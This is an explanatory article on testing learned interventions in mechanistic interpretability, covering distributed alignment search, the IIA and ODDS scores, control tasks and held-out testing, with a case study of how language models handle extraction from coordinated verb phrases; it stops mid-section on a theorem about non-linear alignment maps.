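# Testing learned interventions on held-out inputs and against graded model behaviour

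## What a learned intervention is and what it is meant to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output, where it stores the results and how later steps use them. Much of this work concerns language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every token that could come next. One way to study such a model is to change something inside it while it processes a sentence and observe the effect on its prediction.

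A learned intervention is a change of this kind whose exact form comes from training. Researchers start with a hypothesis, for example that the model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An optimisation procedure then searches the model's internal state for a part whose replacement changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. The search can succeed even when the model itself does not use that part to track number, so researchers need further tests before concluding that it does.

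### Swapping part of an activation

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of sentence openings, "The key next to the counter", which calls for *is*, and "The keys next to the counter", which calls for *are*. When a model processes either opening, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every layer and token position. In pythia-14m, one of the smallest models in a family built for research, each activation has 128 entries.

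An interchange intervention uses both sentences, with the singular one as the base and the plural one as the source. The researcher runs the model on the source and records the activation at a chosen layer and position, for instance at the last token, "counter". The researcher then runs the model on the base, replaces part of its activation at the same layer and position with the same part of the source's, and lets the model continue. If the model now gives *are* a higher probability than the singular verb, even though the base has a singular subject, the replaced part affected the verb prediction.

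Many papers call an interchange intervention "activation patching". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that this name also covers cruder changes, such as setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. The usual argument for preferring interchange interventions is that they insert only values the model computes on some actual input.

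Which part should one swap? Replacing the whole activation shows that the information passes through that place, but not which part of the vector carries it. Replacing a single entry (a "neuron") assumes that the model keeps each concept in an entry of its own, and there is no reason why it should. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and two hidden neurons:

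H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20°. The network outputs "true" when H₁ + H₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true, so it computes logical AND.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network stores x₁ in H₁ and x₂ somewhere else. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source be (1, 1). Moving x₁ from source to base should make both inputs true and flip the answer to "true". But when H₁ takes its source value, 0.60, and H₂ keeps its base value, 0.94, the sum is 1.54 and the answer stays "false". The network does store the two inputs separately, but along directions tilted 20° from the neuron axes.

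### Learning the direction

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and their co-authors introduced in the same paper, finds such directions by gradient descent. In its simplest form it looks for a single direction, and the intervention is

h′ = b + ((s − b)·a)a

Here b and s are the base and source activations, a is a unit vector, and h′ is the activation the model continues with. The dot products b·a and s·a give the positions of the base and source along a. The formula moves the base activation along a until its position matches the source's, and leaves the component orthogonal to a unchanged.

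In the small network, the direction that holds x₁ is a = (0.94, 0.34). Let the base be (0, 1), with activation b = (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 0), with activation s = (0.94, 0.34). Then:

- s − b = (1.28, −0.60)
- (s − b)·a = 1.28 × 0.94 − 0.60 × 0.34 = 1.00
- h′ = (−0.34, 0.94) + 1.00 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28)

The two entries of h′ add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true". It outputs "false" on both the base and the source input, and replacing the whole activation would reproduce the source's "false". AND is true only when x₁ comes from the source and x₂ from the base, so the intervention has changed x₁ and left x₂ in place.

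In a real language model nobody knows a in advance. DAS starts from a random direction, applies the formula to many base–source pairs and adjusts a to reduce a loss. For one direction, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, write the loss as the sum over training pairs of

−log P′(yₛ | b, s)

where yₛ is the source's expected continuation (*are*, in the example) and P′ is the probability that the model gives it after the intervention. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. The only thing that training changes is a, which for pythia-14m means 128 numbers. And the loss falls for one reason only, that the source's continuation has become more probable. It contains no term for how the model normally arrives at *are*.

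DAS also has a more general form, which learns a rotation of the whole activation and swaps several of the rotated coordinates at once. The rotation is the alignment map, the invertible function that re-expresses the activation so that the hypothesised variable can be exchanged. The researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap, but Boundless DAS, the variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too.

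### Two ways to score an intervention

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the model gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. The small network has only four possible inputs, so we can compute its IIA over all sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping along the tilted direction gives the predicted output in all sixteen pairs, an IIA of 1. Swapping H₁, which is the wrong place, gives it in fifteen, an IIA of 0.94. Making no swap gives it in twelve, or 0.75, because the hypothesis predicts no change in most pairs. An IIA therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a wrong intervention on the same pairs.

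A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for all variables would mean that every possible intervention has the same effect in the model as in the hypothesised algorithm. Language has too many possible inputs to test every pair, so in practice researchers estimate IIA from a random sample of inputs, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes. How far the estimate generalises depends on which inputs they sampled.

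IIA counts only whether the output came out as predicted. ODDS, the measure that Arora and colleagues use, also records how far the probabilities moved. Its formula is

ODDS = log [ P(y_b | b) / P(yₛ | b) × P′(yₛ | b, s) / P′(y_b | b, s) ]

with y_b for the base's expected continuation, P for the untouched model and P′ for the model under intervention. Suppose that after "The key next to the counter" a model gives *is* a probability of 0.60 and *are* 0.05, and that after the intervention the figures are 0.10 and 0.40. The first ratio is 12, the second is 4, and the natural logarithm of their product, 48, is 3.87. A value of 0 means no effect, and there is no upper limit.

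The two scores can disagree. If the intervention had only reduced the preference for *is* from 12:1 to 2:1, ODDS would be log 6, or 1.79, but the result would count as a failure under IIA. ODDS also depends only on the probabilities of these two words. Final probabilities of 0.001 for *is* and 0.004 for *are* would again give 3.87, even though the model would then be predicting a different word.

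### Matching the output and matching the process

Researchers want either score to provide evidence of faithfulness. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the usual informal definition, by which an explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes the reasoning that actually produces the model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two things the word covers in practice. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer, over some stated range of inputs. For example, a description of a program that multiplies by repeated addition would give the same outputs as a program that looks up the answers in a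 table, but it would be wrong about how the second program gets them.

LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs near a given input, aims only at behavioural faithfulness. It gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, even if their internals differ. Interchange interventions are a stricter test, because the hypothesis has to predict what happens when the model's internal states are altered. If the base and source are the same sentence, the intervention changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. But IIA and ODDS are still computed from the model's outputs. Mueller and colleagues use IIA as their faithfulness metric in most of their tests of this kind. That is reasonable as a working measure, but a high IIA does not establish that the hypothesis matches the model step by step. Sutter and colleagues state that matching behaviour under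 intervention is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

In the example of "the key" and "the keys", a direction is faithful only if an activation's position along it depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, and the model ordinarily uses that position to choose the verb. A successful swap shows that inserting the source's position changes the verb, but not whether the model relies on that position when there is no intervention.

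### Why success in training is weak evidence

DAS selects a direction because swapping along it produces the predicted output, so a successful swap is much less surprising than it would be for a direction chosen on other grounds. On pythia-14m, Arora and colleagues measured an average ODDS of 0.04 for the random starting direction and 3.91 after a hundred training steps. Some of that gain may come from locating a mechanism, and some from searching 128 dimensions for any direction that works.

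They estimated the second share with a control intervention, replacing the correct continuations with two arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", and training DAS again. No model has a grammatical rule that maps a plural subject to "give", so any effect DAS achieves here comes from the training procedure. On the larger pythia-1b, DAS had the largest average ODDS across tasks with the real labels, 10.74, but only 3.34 remained after subtracting the control's effect. A linear probe, which is trained to classify activations without using the model's output, scored only 3.66 with the real labels but 4.24 after the same subtraction, more than DAS. The score can rise after subtraction because the control's effect is sometimes negative, meaning that the swap moves probability away from the arbitrary word it should favour.

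A second comparison in the same data seems to me more telling than the averages 

of either kind: what happens when the whole activation changes hands. Intuitively, this should be the upper limit, since it brings over everything that the source has at that position. For number agreement across a prepositional phrase, the construction of the key and the counter, pythia-14m behaves accordingly: DAS scores 3.47 and the whole swap 3.28. For the choice between *ever* and *never* after a subject with *no* or *the*, the whole swap scores 0.10 and DAS 5.50. The model gets only 38% of those cases right to begin with, worse than guessing, so there is hardly a mechanism to find.

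Swapping a single direction can have a larger effect than swapping the full vector because it leaves the rest of the activation at the base's values. This creates a combination that neither sentence produces, and training favours directions for which that combination changes the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that a one-dimensional map trained to maximise its effect also had a larger effect than the whole swap.

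DAS can also raise IIA in networks with no training. Geiger and colleagues ran it on randomly initialised networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The problem is worse with more flexible alignment maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), random models often exceeded an IIA of 0.8 with non-linear maps. DAS can still be useful. On number agreement, the trained direction and the whole swap agree closely, as they should if the direction carries what the model uses. But we can't distinguish that case from the *ever* and *never* case using the training score alone.

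### Graded scores and graded behaviour

Geiger, Ibeling and their co-authors argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. IIA measures it on a scale from 0 to 1, so an IIA of 0.8 means that the prediction held for 80% of the pairs. The score is graded even when the behaviour being tested has only two possible values, such as *is* or *are*, or right or wrong.

Graded behaviour is a property of the model's output across items. After "The committee next to the counter", for example, a model might give both verbs a sizeable probability, in proportions that vary with the collective noun. Such cases can distinguish two directions that both reach an IIA of 1 on clear cases such as "keys" and "guards". "Committee" might lie between the singular and plural nouns on one direction, at a point that fits the model's divided prediction, but at the singular extreme on the other. Only the first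 direction would account for the intermediate behaviour, and IIA on the clear cases could not reveal this difference.

Researchers therefore test a learned direction in two ways after training. First, they fix a, apply the same formula to items held out from training, and measure whether the output still moves towards the source's continuation. Second, they project the activations of many items, including intermediate ones, onto a, and check whether an item's position tracks how strongly the model shows the behaviour. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) apply both tests to sentences whose acceptability varies with the verb phrase. They argue that a faithful mechanism has to explain the model's full behaviour, including intermediate cases.

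## A complete example: extraction from coordinated verb phrases

Boguraev and Mahowald study sentences in which the object of a verb is missing from its usual place. In "I know that she bought the bread", the object of *bought* comes right after it. In "I know what she bought", nothing follows the verb, and readers understand *what* as the thing she bought. Linguists call *what* the filler and the empty place after *bought* the gap. A sentence with only one of the two is ungrammatical, as in "I know that she bought", which has a gap but no filler, and "I know what she bought the bread", which has a filler but no gap.

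A filler and its gap can be many words apart, as in "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night", an example from *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2022). But some structures block the link. The linguist John Robert Ross described several of them in 1967 and named them islands, because a phrase inside one cannot move off it. Linguists call such movement extraction. One of Ross's rules, the Coordinate Structure Constraint, forbids extracting from one of two phrases joined by *and* without also extracting from the other. It correctly excludes "I know what she baked cookies and won", where *what* belongs only with *won*. But English speakers readily accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which breaks the same rule.

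Ross already knew there were exceptions. People find other phrases only partly acceptable. All of these sentences have the same structure (a verb phrase, *and*, a second verb, a gap), so the strength of the island must depend on the words. This variation suits both tests, because a researcher can train an intervention on the clear cases and see how it affects the partly acceptable ones.

Islands are also part of an old argument about language learning. Children hear few sentences of this kind and get little correction, yet adults largely agree on which ones are bad. Many linguists have concluded from this that people are born with the relevant constraints. A language model starts without these constraints, so linguists want to know whether and how it learns islands.

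### Ratings from people

The human data come from *Islands Result from Clash of Functions* by Fergus, Belluck and colleagues (2025). They wrote 46 sentences with two joined verb phrases, such as "She woke up and thought of a great solution", and turned each into a question about the object of the second verb. About twenty participants rated each question from 1 (completely unnatural) to 7 (perfectly natural). The question about looking down and seeing averaged 6.29, and "What did she bake cookies and win?" averaged 2.16.

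They explain the difference by meaning. Looking down and seeing something is easy to think of as a single event, whereas baking cookies and winning something are two. They measured this by asking people directly and by comparing how natural each sentence sounded when negated with *and* and with *or*. "She didn't wake up and think of a great solution" sounds natural because it denies one event. The two measures correlated well (r = 0.77), and both predicted the ratings of the questions but not those of the original statements. So the low-rated questions are not bad merely because the original statements are odd.

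Questions also got higher ratings when people took the second verb phrase to be the main idea, and when the first verb had no direct object, as in *looked down*. These factors are correlated across the 46 sentences, and the statistical models failed to converge when Fergus and colleagues entered more than one at a time. They did show that context affects ratings even when the question's wording stays the same. Reading the negated statement first raised a question's average rating by half a point, and putting the queried object in capitals in that statement added another 0.44.

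In *Combined Constructions Must be Compatible*, Fergus and Goldberg treat that study as a pilot and repeat it with 96 sentences and 615 participants. Ratings of the questions ran from 1.67 to 6.33, with a mean of 3.66. The larger set allowed them to fit the factors together. Meaning still predicted the ratings after they controlled for how common the first phrase is and whether its verb has an object, but the missing object also remained a significant predictor. A direction that tracks these ratings in a model could therefore encode any of several things, including whether the first verb has an object.

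To test language models, Boguraev and Mahowald needed pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. "What did she bake cookies and win?" has no natural partner without *what*, so they turned it into "I know what she baked cookies and won" and paired it with "I know that she baked cookies and won". Both stop right after the second verb, where the model's next token indicates either a gap (a full stop) or an upcoming object (*the*). They dropped questions with a filler other than *what*, and questions with further words after the gap, since a left-to-right model has no access to those words at the verb. That left 33 of the 46 phrases. They made each into a template with a changeable beginning ("I know", "I saw") and subject, which can generate hundreds of sentences.

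The ratings are still for the original questions. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that the rewording could change what a verb requires after it, but expect the effect to be small.

### The wh-licensing score

To measure how strongly a model links the filler to the gap, they use a score that Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, devised for an earlier generation of language models. It uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token:

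S(token | context) = −log₂ P(token | context)

With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. The score combines four surprisals, for two possible next tokens after each of two openings:

wh-licensing = [S(*the* | what) − S(*the* | that)] − [S(full stop | what) − S(full stop | that)]

If the model has learned the dependency, *what* should make an object more surprising and a full stop less surprising, so the first bracket should be positive and the second negative. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

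| Opening | P(full stop) | P(*the*) | S(full stop) | S(*the*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I know what she looked down and saw | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 4.32 |
| I know that she looked down and saw | 0.01 | 0.32 | 6.64 | 1.64 |
| I know what she baked cookies and won | 0.04 | 0.16 | 4.64 | 2.64 |
| I know that she baked cookies and won | 0.04 | 0.32 | 4.64 | 1.64 |

The score is (4.32 − 1.64) − (1.32 − 6.64) = 8.00 for the first pair and (2.64 − 1.64) − (4.64 − 4.64) = 1.00 for the second. A complete island should produce a score of 0, which would mean that the choice between *what* and *that* does not affect whether the model predicts a gap. To check the measure, Wilcox and colleagues computed it for a model that only counts short word sequences and cannot connect distant words, and the score was exactly 0.

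One can rearrange the formula into a single logarithm:

wh-licensing = log [ P(full stop | what) / P(*the* | what) × P(*the* | that) / P(full stop | that) ]

This has the same form as ODDS. Suppose the base is the *that* sentence, the source is the *what* sentence, and an intervention makes the model respond to the base exactly as it responds to the source. The intervention's ODDS then equals the pair's wh-licensing score, if both use the same logarithm.

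Adding the two brackets into one score hides which half of the dependency a model has learned, so Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019) stopped doing this in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*. In the invented example, the whole score for the cookies comes from the first bracket. That bracket also measures an expectation rather than a rule of grammar, since "I know what she looked down and saw the cat eating" is grammatical and *the* is not an error there.

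The second verb can also distort the score. "I know that she baked cookies and won" is a complete sentence because *won* doesn't need an object. A model that has learned this will give the full stop a fair probability even after *that*, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to islands. Wilcox and colleagues avoided the problem by placing gaps only where the verb requires an object. The island study took its verbs from the human experiment. Four of the eight phrases it later uses as clear cases of unacceptability end in *won*, *wrote*, *painted* or *read*, none of which needs an object. These verbs add noise to the measure, but they can't explain all the low scores, since *enrolled in* does need an object and the two phrases that end in it also score low.

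### Do the models agree with people?

Boguraev and Mahowald generated 400 sentence pairs for each phrase, averaged the wh-licensing score over them, and correlated the 33 averages with the human ratings. They did this for 25 models from five families (OLMo 2, Qwen2, Gemma 2, GPT-2 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so the scores account for 29% to 64% of the variation in ratings between phrases, depending on the model.

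They also counted how often each model preferred the expected token for the four phrases people liked best and the four they liked least. After *that*, the models consistently preferred an object for both groups. After *what*, most models preferred the gap for the four best phrases, but did so much less often for the four worst. So the groups differ mainly in how the models handle a filler, as one would expect from an island.

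This is good evidence that the models' behaviour is graded and resembles the human pattern, at least in English, the only language studied. It is weaker evidence about how children learn islands because, as Boguraev and Mahowald point out, these models were trained on more text than any learner hears. They also warn that much stronger models might behave differently or produce the same behaviour by other means.

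For the work on mechanisms they chose three small models whose scores correlated strongly with the ratings: gpt2, pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b.

### Applying the mechanism for ordinary questions

A model could implement an island in at least two ways. It might process "what she looked down and saw" with the same mechanism as "what she saw", and that mechanism might fail to operate in "what she baked cookies and won". Or it might have a separate mechanism for joined verb phrases. To find out, Boguraev and Mahowald trained directions on sentences without joined phrases and applied them to the 33 phrases, a method they took from their 2025 work on filler–gap constructions.

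The training pairs matched sentences like "I saw what she got", which should be followed by a full stop, with sentences like "I saw that she got", which should be followed by *the*. Each layer of a transformer, the design that all these models share, has an attention part that brings in information from earlier words and a feed-forward part, the MLP, that transforms the information at each word. DAS learned one direction at a time, and the researchers repeated the training at every layer and word position, intervening separately on the output of the attention heads, the activations inside the MLP, and the output of the whole layer.

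Each direction had a control trained on the same sentence pairs with the two correct labels exchanged. Arora and colleagues had instead trained their controls to produce arbitrary words. The reported effect, ΔODDS, is the ODDS of the real intervention minus the ODDS of its control, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds.

On 100 new pairs of ordinary questions, the directions had strong effects at all three kinds of site. Attention tended to have its effect at earlier places than the MLPs did, and Boguraev and Mahowald infer that attention carries information about the filler forward while the MLPs do the linguistic processing.

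They then used the same directions, without further training, on 100 pairs for each of the 33 phrases. A typical pair was "I saw what she went back and got" and "I saw that she went back and got". The swap had a larger effect for phrases with higher wh-licensing scores, and this correlation was high at all positions in the joined phrase. They conclude that a model uses its ordinary filler–gap mechanism when it accepts extraction from a joined phrase, and that the island blocks this mechanism to varying degrees.

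The direction also worked on phrases like "went back and got", which supports the first half of that conclusion. The training data for DAS contained no joined phrases, so DAS could not have fitted the direction to them. The correlation supports the second half less strongly, because the two measures have the same algebraic form. When *what* and *that* lead to nearly the same prediction, even a swap that transferred the model's whole response would have a small ODDS.

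### Finding what opens and closes the island

*Causal Drawbridges* next looks for the difference in the model between phrases that allow extraction and phrases that don't. The title refers to this difference, which can connect an island to the mainland or cut it off, as a drawbridge does.

Both sentences in a training pair now contain *what*, and only the joined phrase changes. The source might be "I saw what she looked down and saw", followed by a full stop, and the base might be "I saw what she baked cookies and won", followed by *the*. A direction that encodes only whether the sentence has a filler would be useless here, because the base and source would have the same position on it.

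Boguraev and Mahowald selected eight clearly acceptable and eight clearly unacceptable phrases. They required that people and models broadly agree on each phrase, and that the phrases match in length when split into tokens. These are the sixteen, with the mean human rating and the mean wh-licensing score in each model:

| Phrase after "what she" | Human rating | gpt2 | pythia-410m | Qwen2-0.5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
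| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| went home and got | 6.26 | 4.70 | 5.58 | 5.04 |
| came back and talked about | 6.17 | 5.17 | 5.29 | 5.89 |
| woke up and smelled | 6.16 | 5.76 | 5.85 | 7.13 |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| woke up and thought of | 5.79 | 6.35 | 6.86 | 7.06 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| sat back and enjoyed | 5.00 | 5.99 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
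| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| called his boyfriend and painted | 2.28 | 0.25 | −0.65 | 0.01 |
| played soccer and planted | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.80 | −0.57 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| read a magazine and enrolled in | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| loved painting and enrolled in | 2.00 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
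| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

In every model, every acceptable phrase scores higher than every unacceptable one. The averages for gpt2 are 5.25 for acceptable phrases and 0.58 for unacceptable ones, and the other two models have similar averages. However, the first verb has a direct object in all eight unacceptable phrases and in none of the eight acceptable ones, so a direction that encoded only this grammatical difference could also separate the groups perfectly.

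For each of the five seeds, a random draw put six phrases from each group into training and held out the other two. The training set had 400 sentence pairs, which varied in their openings and subjects but contained only twelve different phrases. DAS went through the pairs once, in batches of four, and updated the direction after every four batches, for a total of 25 updates. Training one direction on gpt2 took about five seconds. Training at every layer and position on one graphics processor took about 25 minutes per seed for gpt2 and about 100 minutes for Qwen2-0.5b.

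The base was always an unacceptable sentence and the source always an acceptable one. Normally each sentence in a pair serves as the base and the source in turn, but the loss needs a correct continuation of the source, and "I saw what she baked cookies and won" has no grammatical continuation. Training therefore rewarded a direction only for allowing extraction where the model had blocked it. A mechanism that controls blocking should also be able to block extraction where the model had allowed it, but this design doesn't train for that.

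Boguraev and Mahowald first tested the swap on 100 pairs generated from the four phrases that a given seed had held out, and again found strong effects. In gpt2, for example, swapping the direction in the output of layer 6 at the word *and* gave a ΔODDS of 5.03. With natural logarithms, this means the real intervention shifted the odds about 150 times further than its control did. The model has not yet processed the second verb at that point, so whatever the swap changes there must come from the first half of the phrase.

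### Where the other phrases fall

A successful swap on held-out phrases tests only the two extremes. For the second test, Boguraev and Mahowald argue that a direction that faithfully represents the blocking mechanism should have acceptable phrases at one end, unacceptable phrases at the other, and intermediate phrases in between. The DAS training loss does not favour this ordering, because it depends only on the twelve training phrases. A direction that placed every intermediate phrase at one end could do just as well in training.

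To test this, they generated 100 sentences for each of the 33 phrases, projected the activations onto the learned direction, and averaged the positions for each phrase. They then correlated these averages with the phrases' wh-licensing scores. They report the absolute value of the correlation because the sign is arbitrary. The unit vector a appears twice in the DAS formula, so if it is replaced with −a, the minus signs cancel and the intervention stays the same, but every position changes sign. Different seeds can therefore put the acceptable phrases at opposite ends of the direction.

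The correlations were high across positions in all three models. Boguraev and Mahowald take this as evidence that the directions capture the mechanism behind the graded behaviour. However, the 33 phrases include the twelve that trained each direction, and those twelve alone would produce a sizeable correlation. The seventeen phrases outside the clear groups are more informative, though some may not be intermediate, because the selection also left out phrases on which people and models disagreed or whose length did not fit.

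Swaps had some effect from the first verb onwards, although Boguraev and Mahowald had expected the blocking to take place mainly at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether extraction is possible. In pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b the effect was weak until the last position. In gpt2 it was strong from the words that complete the first verb phrase, such as *down* or *cookies*, through to the second verb. So gpt2's prediction of whether a gap can follow seems to depend more on the first phrase. Boguraev and Mahowald suggest, after the fact, that the first verbs in the acceptable phrases are lighter in meaning and less often transitive, and a simple classifier using word vectors of the first phrase could tell the acceptable and unacceptable phrases apart.

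At the early positions in pythia-410m and Qwen2-0.5b, a phrase's place on the direction correlated strongly with the model's behaviour, yet changing that place had little effect on the output. The information was present, but later computation made little use of it along that direction. A strong correlation at a site therefore does not show that the mechanism operates there. Testing that requires measuring the effect of the swap at the same site.

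In an appendix, Boguraev and Mahowald repeat the analysis with human ratings in place of wh-licensing scores. The correlations were extremely strong at most positions, and higher than those with the models' own scores. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the internal states of language models align with human judgments. But the result is awkward for the claim that the direction controls the model's behaviour, because such a direction should correlate with the model's scores at least as strongly as with human ratings. The wh-licensing score may be noisy, for instance because of verbs like *won*. Or the direction may encode some property of the phrase that people also respond to, such as whether it describes a single event or whether the first verb has an object.

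### What the direction picks out in ordinary text

In the last experiment, Boguraev and Mahowald tried to find out what the direction encodes. They cut English books from Project Gutenberg into chunks of eight tokens, the length of their test sentences, and drew 100,000 at random. They ran gpt2 on each chunk, took the layer 6 activation at the position where the test sentences have *and*, and projected it onto the learned direction. To combine the five seeds, they flipped signs where necessary so that the acceptable end always pointed the same way, then standardised the projections and averaged them.

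Many of the chunks at both ends had an *and* in that position. It often joined two actions near the acceptable end, as in "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see", and joined things near the unacceptable end, as in "meat and bread" and "books and papers". Other words showed a similar split, with *to* (as in "sat down to make") and *for* at the acceptable end and *or* and *nor* at the other. Boguraev and Mahowald derive a new linguistic hypothesis from this, that *and* has two senses with no sharp boundary between them. One adds items to a list, and the other relates two events by sequence or purpose. Only the relational sense lets a filler link to a gap in the second phrase. The hypothesis fits the finding that questions about single events get higher ratings. It also resembles a suggestion by Ross, who derived phrases like "went to the store and bought" from "went to the store to buy".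 However, Ross made a sharp syntactic distinction between the two kinds of *and*, whereas the new hypothesis makes the difference a matter of degree. Psychologists could test it by checking whether reading one kind of *and* makes the same kind easier to process afterwards.

Boguraev and Mahowald call this analysis qualitative and noisy. They do not claim to have worked out the full blocking mechanism, and they say they cannot rule out surface features such as transitivity. Their published list of the 75 most extreme chunks at each end supports that caution. Near the acceptable end it includes "walking back and forth", "went in and out" and "distributed far and wide", where *and* joins two adverbs and there is no second event. Like "looked down and saw" and "woke up and smelled", these chunks have a short adverb or particle right before *and*. In the unacceptable training phrases, such as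 "baked cookies and won" and "ate candy and developed", the word before *and* is the object of the first verb, usually a noun, as it is in "meat and bread". The direction at this position may therefore respond to the kind of word just before *and*, which correlates almost perfectly with acceptability in the sixteen training phrases.

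## Choosing which items to hold out

The direction that Boguraev and Mahowald trained on twelve verb phrases also worked on the four they had held out, but a direction that responded only to the word before *and* could have passed that test too. A held-out test can rule out a false explanation only if that explanation predicts the wrong result for the held-out items.

### Five kinds of new input

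The table uses the island sentences to show what can be new in a test, from the smallest change to the largest.

| What is new | Example | What success rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | A training phrase, subject and opening in a new combination | Memorised sentence pairs | A cue tied to one word, such as *cookies* |
| Words | A training phrase with a subject that never occurred in training | A cue tied to the training subjects | A list of the training phrases |
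| Items | A verb phrase that never occurred in training | A list of the training phrases | A feature common to a whole group, such as an object before *and* |
| Constructions | Another island, as in "I know what she left after she bought" | A cue in the template, such as *and* in a fixed position | A general push towards a full stop and away from *the* |
| Tasks | A question about whether she did one thing or two | A push towards particular output words | A route to the output that the model does not normally use |

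An item is the part of a sentence that carries the property under test, while the other words only fill out the sentence. For example, "baked cookies and won" resists extraction whether the subject is *she* or *the chef*. A researcher who generates hundreds of sentences from twelve such phrases therefore has only twelve items, and a random split of the sentences puts all twelve in both the training and test sets. The island study avoided this by holding out whole phrases.

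The rows also don't form a strict ranking. A new construction built from old words cannot reveal reliance on a cue tied to those words, so a careful test changes several things at once. Mueller and colleagues phrase each sum in their benchmark's arithmetic task in six ways. For a task about people's names, they keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

How much the held-out items should differ from the training items depends on the claim. A claim about how a model handles joined verb phrases needs to be tested on unseen verb phrases. Testing it on other islands is useful but optional, because a model could well process those differently, and a failure there would not refute the claim. A claim about a general mechanism for islands does need that test, since a failure on other islands would count against it.

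### Why some alignment always exists

For a sufficiently flexible alignment map, success on the training inputs is worth nothing at all. Denis Sutter, Julian Minder, Thomas Hofmann and Tiago Pimentel prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable. This holds for text, since one can number all finite strings.
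- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible output, some activation makes the network give that output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map has an IIA of 1 for any algorithm. The assumptions are fairly mild. The four researchers prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second with probability 1, ignoring numerical rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though in practice such models seem able to produce nearly every token.

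The proof works by building a lookup table. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so a map can re-express activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. After one coordinate is swapped from the source into the base, that coordinate identifies the source and the remaining ones identify the base, so together they specify the exact pair. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and the network contributes only its ability to produce every answer.

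Interchange interventions insert only values from real inputs, but this doesn't prevent the damage, which happens when the swapped coordinate is converted back.

Philosophers met this problem long before neural networks were common. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to implement a computation. An early answer required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which the transitions match. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too easy to satisfy. Causal abstraction asks for more:

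τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)), for every i in a stated set

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions on one into interventions on the other. The theorem shows that even this condition becomes trivial when the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions such as which translations should count are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. They also hold that explaining something partly means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. A lookup table built for one set of pairs can't be used to work that out for any pair outside the set.

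Sutter et al. draw a similar conclusion from their own theorem. They describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and note that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on unseen inputs. They therefore think generalisation should play a crucial role in this kind of analysis. Their experiments show how demanding the test of generalisation has to be.

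### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The smaller experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* use a task with four vectors of four numbers each. The answer is "true" if the first two vectors are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. The network has three hidden layers of sixteen neurons. For the non-linear alignment map, the researchers used a reversible network, whose input can be computed from its output. They trained it on 1,280,000 interventions and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

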